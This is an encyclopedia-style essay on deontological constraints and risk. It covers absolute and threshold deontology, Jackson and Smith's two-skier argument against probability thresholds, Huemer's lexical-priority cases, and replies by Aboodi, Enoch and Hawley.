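# Deontological constraints against harming and small probabilities of catastrophic outcomes

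## Constraints against harming, and what uncertainty does to them

In moral philosophy, a constraint is a prohibition on a kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, that holds even when breaking it would have better results. Constraints are the best-known feature of deontology, the family of moral theories on which an act can be wrong even when it would do the most good. They are easiest to state for acts whose effects the agent knows in advance, but hardly any real acts are like that. Driving to the shops, for example, carries some chance of killing a pedestrian, so a person who accepts a constraint against killing has to decide how probable a death must be before the constraint applies. Robert Nozick raised this difficulty in 1974. In 2006, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith used a case about two skiers and an avalanche to turn it into an argument against a class of moral theories.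 The difficulty now also bears on the development of artificial intelligence, which may carry a small chance of human extinction.

### Killing one to save five

Philosophers often introduce constraints through a case called Transplant. Five hospital patients will soon die of organ failure, and their surgeon could save them all by killing a healthy patient and giving them his organs. If the only results that matter are one death or five, consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes alone, seem committed to the killing. Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), describe the ordinary reaction to the surgeon as universal condemnation.

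Someone can condemn the surgeon without accepting a constraint. A consequentialist could count each killing as a very bad outcome and conclude that the surgeon should not kill. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, distinguishes this view from a constraint by asking whether a person ought to do one act of the bad kind to prevent several later acts of the same kind. Rawling describes such a case in *Deontology*. Killing one innocent person would quell a riot, and quelling it is the only way to stop many other people from killing innocents to quell riots of their own. A consequentialist who wants as few such killings as possible will kill the innocent person, while a deontologist who accepts a constraint will refuse.

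Critics find it paradoxical that a constraint against killing can forbid a killing that would prevent more killings. One reply, from Tenenbaum (2017) in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, is that "Do not kill" tells each person how to act and is not an instruction to prevent a certain state of affairs. On this reading, the agent has no total number of killings to minimize. But it is then unclear what a probability should multiply when the outcome of an act is uncertain.

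### Doing harm and allowing it

A surgeon who leaves the healthy patient alone lets five people die. The constraint makes sense only if killing is harder to justify than letting die, and not everyone accepts that it is. James Rachels challenged the idea with two cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

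Warren Quinn's answer seems right for present purposes. The distinction between killing and letting die concerns how much it takes to justify an act. Neither man has any justification, so we can't tell from the equal vileness of their acts which would have been easier to justify. Frances Kamm has a case that tests justification more directly. Many people think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. But if there are five people on each track, the bystander must leave the trolley alone. If killing and letting die were morally equivalent, it would not matter which five died.

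The distinction between doing and allowing harm is independent of how likely the harm is. Suppose a woman adds small amounts of poison to her victim's meals, with a 20% chance that he will survive, and he dies. She killed him, and this would still be true if the chance of his death had been only one in a million. Someone who fails to water a houseplant when nobody else is there to do so allows it to die, even though its death is certain. The distinction therefore determines which harms a constraint covers, but not how likely those harms must be for the constraint to apply.

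### Absolute and moderate constraints

An *absolute* constraint is one that no amount of good can override. If the constraint against killing an innocent person is absolute, such a killing is impermissible however much good it would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists Immanuel Kant, Elizabeth Anscombe, Alan Gewirth and John Finnis as absolutists. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". According to *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010), Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish a person for a crime that person did not commit. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that intentionally killing the innocent is always wrong, according to *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling 2011).

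A *moderate* constraint is overridden when enough good is at stake. Philosophers usually call this view "threshold deontology", and Michael Moore is among its defenders. Alexander and Moore's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example in which a hidden nuclear device will kill many people unless someone tortures an innocent person. A moderate can hold that the torture is wrong if it would save two lives and permissible if it would save a thousand. According to Rawling, the absolutist takes the reason against killing an innocent person to be infinitely strong, while the moderate takes its strength to be finite, though greater than the value of the life would suggest.

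Moderates avoid the charge of fanaticism, but they have to say how many lives must be at stake before one may kill an innocent person, and why the threshold should be, say, a thousand rather than nine hundred. Alexander has pointed out that any exact threshold has an odd consequence. Suppose the threshold is a thousand and 999 people are in danger. It seems that one may put one more person in danger to reach the threshold, and then kill the innocent person to save them all.

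Philosophers disagree about whether there are still any absolutists. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch complained that almost no secular deontologist today is one, but Huemer listed apparent counterexamples, which Tarsney finds credible. The answer matters less to the problem of risk than it might seem, because moderates tend to set the threshold for breaking a constraint so high that their verdicts mostly match the absolutist's. A thousand lives do not depend on whether a driver or doctor breaks a constraint on an ordinary day. So moderates must also explain how constraints apply to a 1% chance of killing someone.

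### Two things called a threshold

The word "threshold" does double duty in this literature, and the two uses are easy to run together.

The *benefit threshold* is the amount of good that makes it permissible to break a moderate constraint, for example a thousand lives saved. Absolutists have no benefit threshold. The *probability threshold*, which Huemer calls the "risk threshold", is the probability of breaking a constraint above which an act is impermissible, for example a 0.1% chance of killing an innocent person. Absolutists can have a probability threshold, and they probably need one, because even ordinary acts like leaving the house carry some chance of killing someone.

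Someone who accepts both thresholds is permitted to kill one person for certain to save five thousand, because the benefit is large enough to override the constraint. She may not run a 5% risk of killing one person to save ten, because the risk is too high for the constraint to lapse and ten lives are too few to override it. She may run a 0.01% risk to save the ten, because the constraint does not apply at that level and she need only weigh the act's likely good and bad effects. An absolutist with the same probability threshold would agree with her about both risks but reject the certain killing. Moderates can disagree about whether the two thresholds should interact, so that a smaller chance of killing needs a smaller benefit to justify it.

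### What the facts allow and what the evidence allows

A probability threshold presupposes that what a person may do can depend on what that person knows. A case in Weatherson's *Running Risks Morally* (2014) shows why it can. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that she is fairly sure holds sweetening syrup. Then she remembers that last week she had some arsenic in a similar bottle.

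If the bottle does hold syrup, pouring it in is *objectively permissible*, because nothing is wrong with it given all the facts. It is still a terrible thing to do, and it is not *subjectively permissible*, because given what Carla has to go on, she is risking her guests' lives for a slightly better cake. An act can also be subjectively permissible but objectively wrong. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, describes firefighters who start a controlled burn in the morning to reduce the danger of wildfire. In the afternoon the wind changes and blows the fire towards a town. Starting the burn was wrong given all the facts, but it may have been subjectively permissible if nobody had any reason to expect the change.

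"Given what she has to go on" can mean Carla's beliefs or her evidence. If she recalls the arsenic but convinces herself that the bottle is fine, her act is permissible relative to her beliefs but not relative to her evidence. Lazar stays neutral between these readings. The evidence reading suits a constraint against harming better, since on the belief reading a person could make a reckless act permissible by refusing to think about the risk.

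When people are uncertain, what they should do depends on how bad the possible mistakes would be as well as how likely they are. Frank Jackson used a case about a doctor, Jill, to refute the natural assumption that people should do whatever is most likely to be objectively right. Jill's patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe A, even though she knows that it is not objectively the best choice and that B and C each have an even chance of being the best.

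### Multiplying by probabilities

The standard way to take both into account is *expected value*: the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral uncertainty has figures for Jill's choice. Let a complete cure be worth 100, partial relief 90, and the patient's death −100. Then:

- Drug A: 1 × 90 = 90
- Drug B, and likewise drug C: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100) = 0

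Drug A wins easily. (A death is surely worse than −100 on a scale where curing a rash is worth 100, but that only widens the gap.)

Consequentialists can use this method almost unchanged because they already assign a value to every outcome. But constraints prohibit kinds of act, and it is not obvious what number to assign to "killing an innocent person". If an absolutist picks a large finite number, then as long as the value of saved lives keeps adding up, enough of them will outweigh the killing, so the constraint is not absolute. If the number is minus infinity, a one-in-a-million chance of killing counts exactly as much as a certainty, because one millionth of infinity is still infinity.

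Tenenbaum thinks the problem is more basic than finding the right figure. Multiplying a wrong's weight by its probability makes sense for an agent who is trying to bring about as much of something as possible, as when an investor compares expected returns, but a deontologist is not trying to do that. If lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, the prohibition on lying doesn't settle whether running a 10% risk of saying something false expresses a tenth as much disrespect, or perhaps none.

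Lazar, himself a deontologist, is less worried. He holds that the numbers in decision theory (the formal study of choice under uncertainty) only represent how strongly an agent's reasons support one outcome over another, and that those reasons can include reasons against killing. But he concedes that deontologists cannot use one common argument for maximising expected value, that it gives the best results in the long run. People who think that good results cannot justify a killing can hardly accept a rule about killing because of its good results. So even if deontologists can find the numbers, they need some other reason to maximise expected value.

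Probability still seems to matter to constraints, as Tenenbaum's own example suggests. A truck driver can save several days by cutting across farmland where local children play, but from the cab he would not see a child in his way. During the school holidays, when children are often about, he must not do it, even if the truck is carrying food to a famine. At harvest time a strictly enforced rule keeps the children off the fields, though he still cannot be certain that none is there. Tenenbaum thinks that if he is carrying the famine relief then, he is required to drive across. The good at stake is the same in both seasons, but the chance of running over a child is lower at harvest time.

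A constraint against harming stops applying somewhere as the probability of harm falls, but the two simplest accounts of where it stops both fail. If any chance of breaking a constraint made an act wrong, nothing would be permissible. Huemer points out that whatever a person does now might break some forgotten promise, so an absolutist about promises would have to condemn every act. If an act were wrong only when it was certain to break a constraint, constraints would hardly ever apply, because hardly anything is certain. A poisoner could say that she had broken no rule because her victim might have survived. Everyone in the debate wants an answer between these two. If it is wrong to do what is certain to kill an innocent person, whatever good would come of it, is it also wrong to do what has a 10% chance of killing one, or a 1% chance, or a one-in-a-million chance?

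## The argument that absolute constraints cannot handle risk

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) argued that absolutists cannot explain what people should do when they are unsure whether an act would break a constraint. In their example, a skier heading down a mountain will soon set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save them only by shooting the skier dead, but can't tell whether the skier is trying to kill the ten or has no idea that they are there.

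According to the theory the marksman accepts, he ought to kill a culpable aggressor when nothing else will save the aggressor's victims, and he must never kill an "innocent threat", someone who endangers others through no fault of his own. If he knew whether the skier was culpable or innocent, he could tell from the theory what he should do, but he knows only the probability that the skier is innocent.

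Many absolutists would reject the second part of this theory. Huemer cites Anscombe, Nozick and Alan Donagan as absolutists who would not agree that killing an innocent threat is always wrong, so he prefers an example about criminal trials. The skier example is not essential, though, because the argument needs only a kind of act that is wrong whatever the consequences and an agent who is unsure whether her act is of that kind. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, raises the same problem with a variant of Jill's choice between drugs, in which the doctor believes that she must never harm a patient and has no safe third drug.

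### Three rules for the marksman

Whether shooting is objectively permissible depends on whether the skier is guilty, which the marksman doesn't know. He needs a rule that uses the probability that the skier is innocent, and Jackson and Smith considered three.

The strictest rule forbids shooting if there is any chance that the skier is innocent. There is always some chance, so the marksman could never kill an aggressor in anyone's defence, even though his theory requires it. As Huemer's example of forgotten promises showed, such a rule would forbid many other acts too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral uncertainty adds that the rule would demand too much even if someone could follow it, for example by doing nothing.

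The most lenient rule applies the absolute prohibition only when the skier is certain to be innocent. Even if the marksman is 99% sure of the skier's innocence, saving enough lives in the valley would justify shooting. A defender could soften this by requiring the benefits to far exceed the harm, as Huemer notes, but some number of lives would still justify shooting.

The remaining option is a probability threshold, say 5%. Above it, the marksman must not shoot, however many people will die. Below it, he may shoot if enough good will come of it, and saving ten lives is presumably enough. The threshold could be lower for a constraint against killing than for one against breaking promises. Most people would choose this rule, and Jackson and Smith's main argument is against it.

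Philosophers had discussed the choice between all risks, no risks and some risks before 2006. Lee-Stronach traces it to Shelly Kagan's 1991 book *The Limits of Morality*, and notes that Dennis McKerlie concluded in 1986 that theories of rights cannot handle risk. According to Huemer, an argument like Jackson and Smith's against thresholds was published in 1983. Later writers have mostly responded to Jackson and Smith's version of the argument.

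### Two skiers

Now suppose there are two skiers on different paths, and each will trigger an avalanche that kills a different group of ten. The marksman thinks each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, and the two chances are independent.

Since 4% is below the 5% threshold, he may shoot the first skier, and for the same reason he may shoot the second. But consider what happens if he shoots both:

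- The chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216.
- The chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.9216 = 0.0784, or 7.84%.

This risk of killing an innocent person is above the 5% that the rule allows. The rule therefore forbids the marksman from shooting both skiers, no matter how many lives that would save, even though it permits each shooting taken separately.

Choosing a different threshold does not help, because for any threshold below 100%, enough permissible risks will add up to an impermissible one. If each skier has a probability *p* of being innocent, the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 2*p* − *p*². With a threshold of 5%, the problem arises for two skiers whenever *p* is between about 2.5% and 5%. When *p* is smaller, it takes more skiers to exceed the threshold. For example, it takes 52 if each has a 0.1% chance of being innocent.

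The conflict is sharper if the marksman is required, not merely permitted, to shoot each skier. This is a natural reading, since under the theory he ought to kill culpable aggressors to save their victims. Then he ought to shoot the first, he ought to shoot the second, and he ought not to shoot both. If he shoots only one, he lets ten people die whom he ought to have saved. Jackson and Smith call this an "especially implausible kind of moral dilemma", and it does seem odder than the usual kind, because the marksman can easily shoot both skiers, whereas someone who has promised to be in two places at noon cannot keep both promises.

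### Why permissible acts should combine

Philosophers call the principle at stake *agglomeration*. In Tarsney's version, which concerns obligations, a person who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both. Huemer prefers a version, "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", that also covers permissions: if it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both.

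Huemer's principle includes the words "whether or not" to handle cases like the following. Susan can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but if she cuts both, it will explode. She may therefore cut either wire but not both. This is not a counterexample to the principle, because once she has cut the blue wire, she may no longer cut the red one. By contrast, shooting one skier does not affect whether the other is innocent or how many people the other will kill.

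A defender of the threshold might answer that the rule applies only to single acts. Each of the marksman's two shots meets the standard, so the pair doesn't need to be judged separately. Jackson and Smith reply with a case in which he can kill both skiers with one bullet. Firing it is a single act with a 7.84% chance of killing an innocent person, so the rule forbids it. The rule therefore lets the marksman kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one. This is hard to believe, since the same people live and die either way and he has the same evidence about them.

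The opposite answer is to count the risks that the marksman has already run. Having shot the first skier, he has already run most of the 5% risk he is allowed, so he may not shoot the second. Whether he may shoot the second skier then depends on whether he has shot the first, so the threshold rule does not violate Huemer's principle. But ten people die because the marksman happened to start with the other slope, though this may not sound too bad when there are only two skiers.

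### Criminal trials

Huemer thinks that counting earlier risks loses whatever plausibility it has when there are millions of acts. His example is criminal punishment. An absolutist who shares Anscombe's view about punishing the innocent has to decide how sure a court must be before it convicts. A court that must be certain can never convict anyone, but under any lower standard a large enough court system will punish some innocent people, and those who set it up know this in advance.

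Suppose that the threshold is 5%, and that courts convict only when the chance of innocence is one in 20,000, a thousandth of the threshold. After about 1,030 convictions at that level of doubt, the chance that at least one innocent person has gone to prison passes 5%. After a million, the expected number of innocent prisoners is 50. If the threshold applies to the whole series of convictions, the absolutist has to condemn this system and almost any other criminal justice system that a large society could run.

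The absolutist also has to say whose earlier risks count. If everyone's do, each jury must count the risks run by every other jury, and the standard of proof rises towards certainty as the courts decide more cases. If only a jury's own risks count, different defendants face different standards. A jury that has never convicted anyone could convict at 95% confidence, while one that had already convicted a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence would need about 99%. Members of the same jury might even need different levels of confidence, depending on how often they had served before. Nobody thinks a defendant's fate should depend on the jurors' earlier cases.

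In the trial argument, Huemer says that if it is wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, it also seems wrong to set up a system that one knows will punish some innocent people. This step is less secure than the arithmetic, because a judge can know that a few of the people she has sentenced are innocent without knowing that any particular one is. An absolutist could say that Anscombe's prohibition applies only when the judge knows that the particular defendant is innocent. That would allow courts to operate, but it would not settle whether a judge may sentence a man who she thinks has a 30% chance of being innocent.

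### Every theory with lexical priorities

Views other than deontology also face this problem. One consideration has *lexical priority* over another when it outweighs any amount of the other, as absolute constraints do. Huemer showed that the problem comes from this structure, so it arises for any view that gives one reason priority over every quantity of some good, even if the view does not concern killing or rights.

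Many such views are not deontological. On the standard reading, John Stuart Mill held that intellectual pleasures are better than any quantity of sensory ones. Cardinal Newman thought that a single venial sin was worse than any amount of worldly suffering. Derek Parfit suggested that some losses, such as the loss of Mozart's music, are so bad that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for them. Someone who held Mill's view only as a guide to living her own life well would still have to decide what to do about a 4% chance of a higher pleasure.

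Huemer develops the point with a donor who accepts Parfit's view and wants to do the most good. She can give to a charity that will greatly improve the lives of poor people whose lives are barely worth living, or to an art school whose students might produce a masterpiece. If any chance of a masterpiece takes priority, she and everyone else should give everything to art, since nearly anyone has a tiny chance of producing one if a donor pays for the training. If a masterpiece counts only when it is certain, the prospect of one will never affect her decisions, because no gift is certain to produce one.

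Suppose she tries a threshold of 5%. She has $20,000, and two struggling artists each need $10,000 to keep working. With her support, each has a 4% chance of producing a masterpiece. Neither gift reaches the threshold alone, so in each case she would do better to give the $10,000 to the poor. But if she supports both artists, the chance of at least one masterpiece is 7.84%, which is above the threshold and so outweighs anything the money could do for the poor. So supporting both is the best thing she can do, even though each gift is a mistake on its own.

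This violates a companion principle that Huemer calls "Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right": if it is inappropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and inappropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is inappropriate to do both. Theories that give lexical priority to a reason *against* some kind of act, as absolute constraints do, conflict with Two Rights, while theories that give it to a reason *for* some kind of act conflict with Two Wrongs.

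### Limiting the constraint to intended harm

An absolutist might hope to avoid this problem by making the constraint absolute only for intentional harm. The doctrine of double effect draws an important moral distinction between harm that a person intends and harm that she only foresees as a side effect. Under its absolutist form, it is always wrong to harm an innocent person intentionally, but not always wrong to do something that will harm one as a side effect. People use the doctrine to explain why a pilot may not bomb civilians to break the enemy's morale, but may sometimes bomb a munitions factory when he expects some civilians nearby to die.

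The doctrine seems to make the strictest of the three rules workable. A driver can apparently be certain that he isn't trying to kill a pedestrian, even though he can't be certain that he won't kill one. If he is certain of his intentions, the absolutist can forbid any act that carries a chance of intentionally harming an innocent person and still let him drive.

Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be certain even of their intentions. Some intentions may be unconscious, and the driver may have one. The objection holds even if no such intentions exist, because the driver can't rule them out completely and the strictest rule forbids any chance at all. Huemer allows that the absolutist could deal with this by limiting the constraint to conscious intentions.

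Even with that repair, the doctrine does not help the marksman. He knows that he intends to kill the skier, but he doesn't know whether the skier is innocent, and he can't find out by examining his own mind. Similarly, a judge passing sentence knows that he intends to punish the defendant but may be unsure whether the defendant is guilty. So the absolutist still has to say how likely it must be that the target is innocent before intentional harm becomes impermissible, and the only available answers are the same three rules.

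The absolutist could build innocence into the intention, so that an act is wrong only if it is intentional under the description "harming someone innocent". The marksman would then do nothing wrong, since he has no wish to harm anyone innocent. Jackson and Smith considered a similar principle and concluded that it fails. Huemer argues against the version he considers with the example of a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Many civilians will almost certainly die, and this is the standard example of what the doctrine of double effect forbids. But the pilot can say that he did not care whether the inhabitants were innocent, since his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been enemy soldiers. He was not aiming at their innocence, so the revised principle does not forbid what he did.

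To condemn him, the absolutist has to say that intentionally harming people violates the constraint if one has good reason to believe they are innocent. The absolutist must then say how good the reason has to be, which is the marksman's question again. Restricting the constraint to intended harm may well be right for ordinary driving, but it does not solve the problem in cases where someone means to harm a person who might be innocent, including cases in war, punishment and the defence of others.

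### The implementation problem

Huemer recommends that deontologists avoid this difficulty by giving up absolute constraints and becoming moderates. He thinks a moderate can give a small chance of breaking a constraint a correspondingly small weight, with no cut-off at which the weight becomes infinite. According to Lee-Stronach, Jackson and Smith argued in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (2016), ten years after their first paper, that moderate deontology has the problem too.

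A moderate can face the same problem. Suppose she would allow the killing of an innocent person to save a thousand lives, and also has a probability threshold of 5%. She may shoot either skier, because the 4% risk is below her threshold, but she may not shoot both, because the combined risk is 7.84% and only twenty lives are at stake. She is in the same position as the absolutist unless the two avalanches together threaten at least a thousand people. The conflict comes from her probability threshold, and a moderate who does without one, as Huemer suggests, avoids it. The two-skier argument is therefore best read as an argument against probability thresholds, and it is most serious for absolutists because they have the fewest alternatives.

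In their 2016 chapter, Jackson and Smith also tightened the argument in response to Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, who proposed applying the threshold separately to each possible victim. Jackson and Smith pointed out, as Huemer had, that one person can face several risks. Suppose a man faces a 4% chance of a wrongful death today and, if he survives, another 4% chance tomorrow. His total risk is 7.84%, the same as before, but only one person is involved.

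### Why 5%?

Another objection, made in the chapter and also by Douglas Portmore, is that any particular threshold looks arbitrary. Why should the greatest acceptable risk of killing an innocent person be 0.1% rather than 0.2% or 0.01%?

Tarsney uses a case about a promise to separate two worries about thresholds. Someone has tickets to a big game this afternoon but vaguely remembers telling a friend, Petunia, that he would help paint her house, and he can't reach her to ask. Suppose the threshold lies between 27% and 28%. If the chance that he promised is 27%, there is nothing at all wrong with going to the game, but if it is 28%, he is strictly prohibited from going. The first worry is that such an abrupt change is hard to believe at any point on the scale. The second is that, even if there is such a point, nothing seems to make it this one, and nobody has any idea how to find it.

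An arbitrary threshold is harder to accept in a constraint against killing than in a law such as a speed limit. People accept a speed limit of 50, though it could as well have been 48, because drivers need some definite number and a legislature can pick one. But a constraint against killing is not supposed to be picked by anyone. The exact figure also matters much more for the absolutist than for a legislature. If the threshold is 5%, the marksman may shoot a skier who is 4.9% likely to be innocent in order to save ten people, but he may not shoot one who is 5.1% likely to be innocent even to save a million.

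An absolutist could reply that the boundary is vague, like the boundary between short and tall people. This would weaken the complaint about abruptness, but it would not explain why the vague region lies around 5% rather than 20%. It also would not solve the problem of the two skiers. If every risk below 5% is clearly acceptable and every risk above 7% clearly isn't, the marksman may still shoot each skier at a 4% risk but may not shoot both.

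### Which premises a defender could deny

Jackson and Smith showed that three rules have unwelcome results but did not rule out other rules, and Lee-Stronach calls their general conclusion a conjecture. All three rules make permissibility depend on the probability that the act breaks the constraint. A defender could say that permissibility depends on something else, such as what the agent knows.

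In later work, Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, replaces part of the conjecture with a proof. He starts from conditions that both sides seem to accept:

- The theory gives a verdict on every risky act.
- Some acts are absolutely impermissible even though they are not certain to break a constraint.
- Some acts are permissible even though they might break one.
- Morally equivalent acts in morally equivalent situations get the same verdict.

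He then shows that no theory of a certain type can meet all of them. Such a theory has to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable risks, whether by probability, expected value or some other statistical measure. Small acceptable risks can always add up to a package equivalent to an unacceptable risk. The theory then permits each act individually but forbids them as a set, which violates the last condition.

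Jackson and Smith define an absolutist theory as one on which an act is absolutely impermissible because of what it is like in itself, regardless of the alternatives. They had good reason to define it this way, since they wanted to exclude utilitarianism, which forbids without exception every act that fails to maximize utility. But their argument also depends on this definition, and a defender of absolute constraints could reject it. The defender could hold that a constraint requires people to choose the least wrongful act available, so that whether an act is impermissible depends on the alternatives. Lee-Stronach thinks that many supposed absolutists are better understood as holding this kind of view.

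Other defenders may accept the definition but object to how the argument treats the two shootings. They can deny that the pair is a separate act with its own moral status, though they would then have to explain the single-bullet case. They can deny that the risks to the two skiers add up to a single risk of breaking the constraint, since shooting one skier puts the other in no more danger. Or they can accept that each shooting is permissible and the pair is not, and reject Two Rights. That principle is very plausible, but someone who is more confident that killing the innocent is always wrong than that two permissible acts are always permissible together could reasonably take the skiers as a counterexample to it.

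## Defences of a probability threshold

In the two-skier argument, a 4% chance of wrongly killing one man and a 4% chance of wrongly killing another combine into a 7.84% chance of breaking the constraint. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, replied that some absolutists have no reason to combine the two chances.

Their reply depends on why it is wrong to kill an innocent person. One common answer is that the victim has a right not to be killed, and so is entitled to object. A theory that explains constraints this way is "patient-based", where the patient is the person the act is done to. It is also "individualistic" if it holds that only individual people, and not groups, have such rights.

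### A pair of skiers is not a third person

An absolutist with a theory of this kind can apply the threshold to each person separately. The marksman has a 4% chance of wronging each skier he shoots, whether or not he also shoots the other. If he shoots both, he has a 7.84% chance of wronging at least one of them, but each skier can object only to his own 4% chance of being wronged. The two skiers together are not a further person with a stronger objection, so with a threshold of 5%, the marksman may shoot both.

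This removes the conflict with agglomeration. It also makes the number of bullets irrelevant, since one bullet and two bullets expose each skier to the same risk. And it explains why a jury's earlier convictions don't matter, since a defendant can object to weak evidence in his own case but not to how many other people the jurors have sent to prison.

Some absolutists can't use this reply, so the two-skier argument still works against them. Suppose someone refuses to kill innocent people mainly because she doesn't want to be a killer. She cares about the chance that she kills any innocent person, which is 7.84% if she shoots both skiers. The same goes for someone who thinks the duty is owed to "whoever is innocent" rather than to each particular person, because every extra shot makes it more likely that someone she shoots is innocent.

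### Several risks to one person

Even on the individual reading, risks can add up when they all fall on the same person. Huemer raised this objection, as did Jackson and Smith, but Huemer allowed that such cases may be less troubling because they are rarer than cases with many potential victims.

How rare they are depends on what the agent is unsure about. If the marksman has to shoot the same skier twice, the second shot doesn't raise the chance that he shoots an innocent man, because the skier is either innocent both times or neither time. The risks add up only if they are at least partly independent. For example, if a court convicts a man of two unrelated burglaries, on separate evidence, and there is a 4% chance that he is innocent of each, there is a 7.84% chance that it punishes him for something he did not do. Similarly, a doctor who treats one patient for three conditions, with an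 independent 2% chance of harm from each drug, has a 5.88% chance of harming her.

If the threshold covers everything that one agent does to one person, the court must acquit the man of one burglary and the doctor must leave one condition untreated. This is hard to accept. The alternative is to apply the threshold to each act separately, even when the acts affect the same person. Aboodi and colleagues hold that the moral status of a complex act derives entirely from the status of its parts, which favours this alternative. But the reason for not adding up the risks to the two skiers was that nobody bears the total, whereas the doctor's patient does bear it and can object to the whole course of treatment. So the defence needs some other reason for not adding up her risks, and it is not obvious what that would be.

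### Policies that are certain to kill someone

A more serious objection comes from acts that spread a risk over many people. Huemer describes a soldier, Joe, who is fighting a just war and can end it in any of three ways. Each would save many times more lives than it would take. He could shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He could bomb a building that holds 500 people, who are either all innocent (10% likely) or all combatants. Or he could let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people.

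| Tactic | Chance of wrongly killing any given person at risk | Expected number of innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy a random city | 10% | 1,000,000 |

Suppose that the threshold forbids imposing a risk greater than 10% on any individual. Then Joe may not shoot the brother, but he may bomb the building or destroy a city. If he can only shoot the brother or launch the missile, he must launch the missile. Changing the threshold does not help, because Huemer could change the number of cities to match.

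Aboodi and colleagues reply to a milder case of the same kind, the punishment of criminals. A state that punishes thousands of people can foresee that some of them will be innocent. Aboodi and colleagues argue that the state does not intentionally break the constraint, provided that the evidence in each case meets the threshold, because it does not aim to punish innocent people.

In *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, Youngjae Lee argues that the distinction between intending and foreseeing is not enough to absolve the state of responsibility when innocent people die because of a policy choice, such as the choice to require proof beyond reasonable doubt. If Lee is right, the distinction is also unlikely to absolve the state when its own officials lock up innocent people.

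The distinction would not excuse Joe, since he means to kill the people in the city. But a defender could say that the threshold was meant only for doubts about whether the target is innocent. The marksman has that kind of doubt, while Joe has no doubt that the people in the ten cities are innocent and is unsure only which of them will die. Firing the missile is therefore intentionally killing innocent people. On this version, the absolute constraint covers only intentional harm, so it does not rule out ordinary driving, and the threshold for each person applies when a target might be innocent.

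This is probably the best form of the view, and it rules out the missile. But it still requires Joe to bomb the building and spare the brother, because his doubt in both cases is about innocence, and only the brother's chance of being innocent is above 10%. Joe would therefore have to accept 50 expected innocent deaths to avoid about 0.1 expected innocent deaths.

It also gives an awkward answer in a case that Kowalczyk discusses and that the blog post *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* describes. Two of three people will die unless someone pushes the third off a bridge. All three are inside suitcases, and nobody knows who is in which. A push would lower each person's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3, so all of them would want it. Yet the constraint forbids the push because it would intentionally kill someone known to be innocent. If constraints rest on what each person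 is entitled to object to, it is hard to see which of the three has an objection to the push.

The individual reading doesn't determine what the threshold should be, but it clarifies the question, which is how great a chance of being wrongly killed one person must put up with for the sake of others. The reply to the two-skier argument works equally well with a threshold of 1% or 20%, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The reading also matters for a single risk that everyone alive shares, since each person's chance of harm may be below the threshold, whatever its value.

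### Hawley's two-step rule

In *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008), a reply to Jackson and Smith, Patrick Hawley accepts that the combined risk is 7.84% but denies a different premise, that the marksman may shoot each skier *whether or not he shoots the other*. Under Hawley's rule, the agent first eliminates every option whose chance of breaking a constraint is above the threshold, then chooses among the rest, for example by maximizing expected value.

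The marksman has four options:

- Shoot neither skier: no chance of killing an innocent person, nobody saved.
- Shoot only the first: a 4% chance, ten people saved.
- Shoot only the second: a 4% chance, ten people saved.
- Shoot both: a 7.84% chance, twenty people saved.

With a 5% threshold, the first step eliminates the last option. Under the second step, he should shoot one skier, and it can be either. If there were twelve people below one of the slopes, he should shoot the skier on that slope. He ought to shoot one or the other, but it is not true that he ought to shoot the first and also ought to shoot the second, so there is no conflict with agglomeration. The rule forbids killing both, even if he could hit them with one bullet.

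The rule is consistent, but it lets people die for reasons that have nothing to do with them. Suppose there are 52 skiers, each with a 0.1% chance of being innocent. The marksman may shoot 51 of them, with a 4.97% chance of killing an innocent person, but he may not shoot the last. The ten people below the last slope die even though the skier above them is 99.9% likely to be a murderer. Huemer objected to roughly Hawley's view on the grounds that it would make a jury's standard of proof depend on its earlier convictions, and the two-step rule does not avoid this problem.

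The first step can also eliminate every option. Imagine a pilot whose plane is failing and who can come down in only two places, one with a 10% chance of killing a bystander and the other with a 60% chance. A 5% threshold eliminates both. But she should obviously choose the 10% risk, so she is not in a dilemma.

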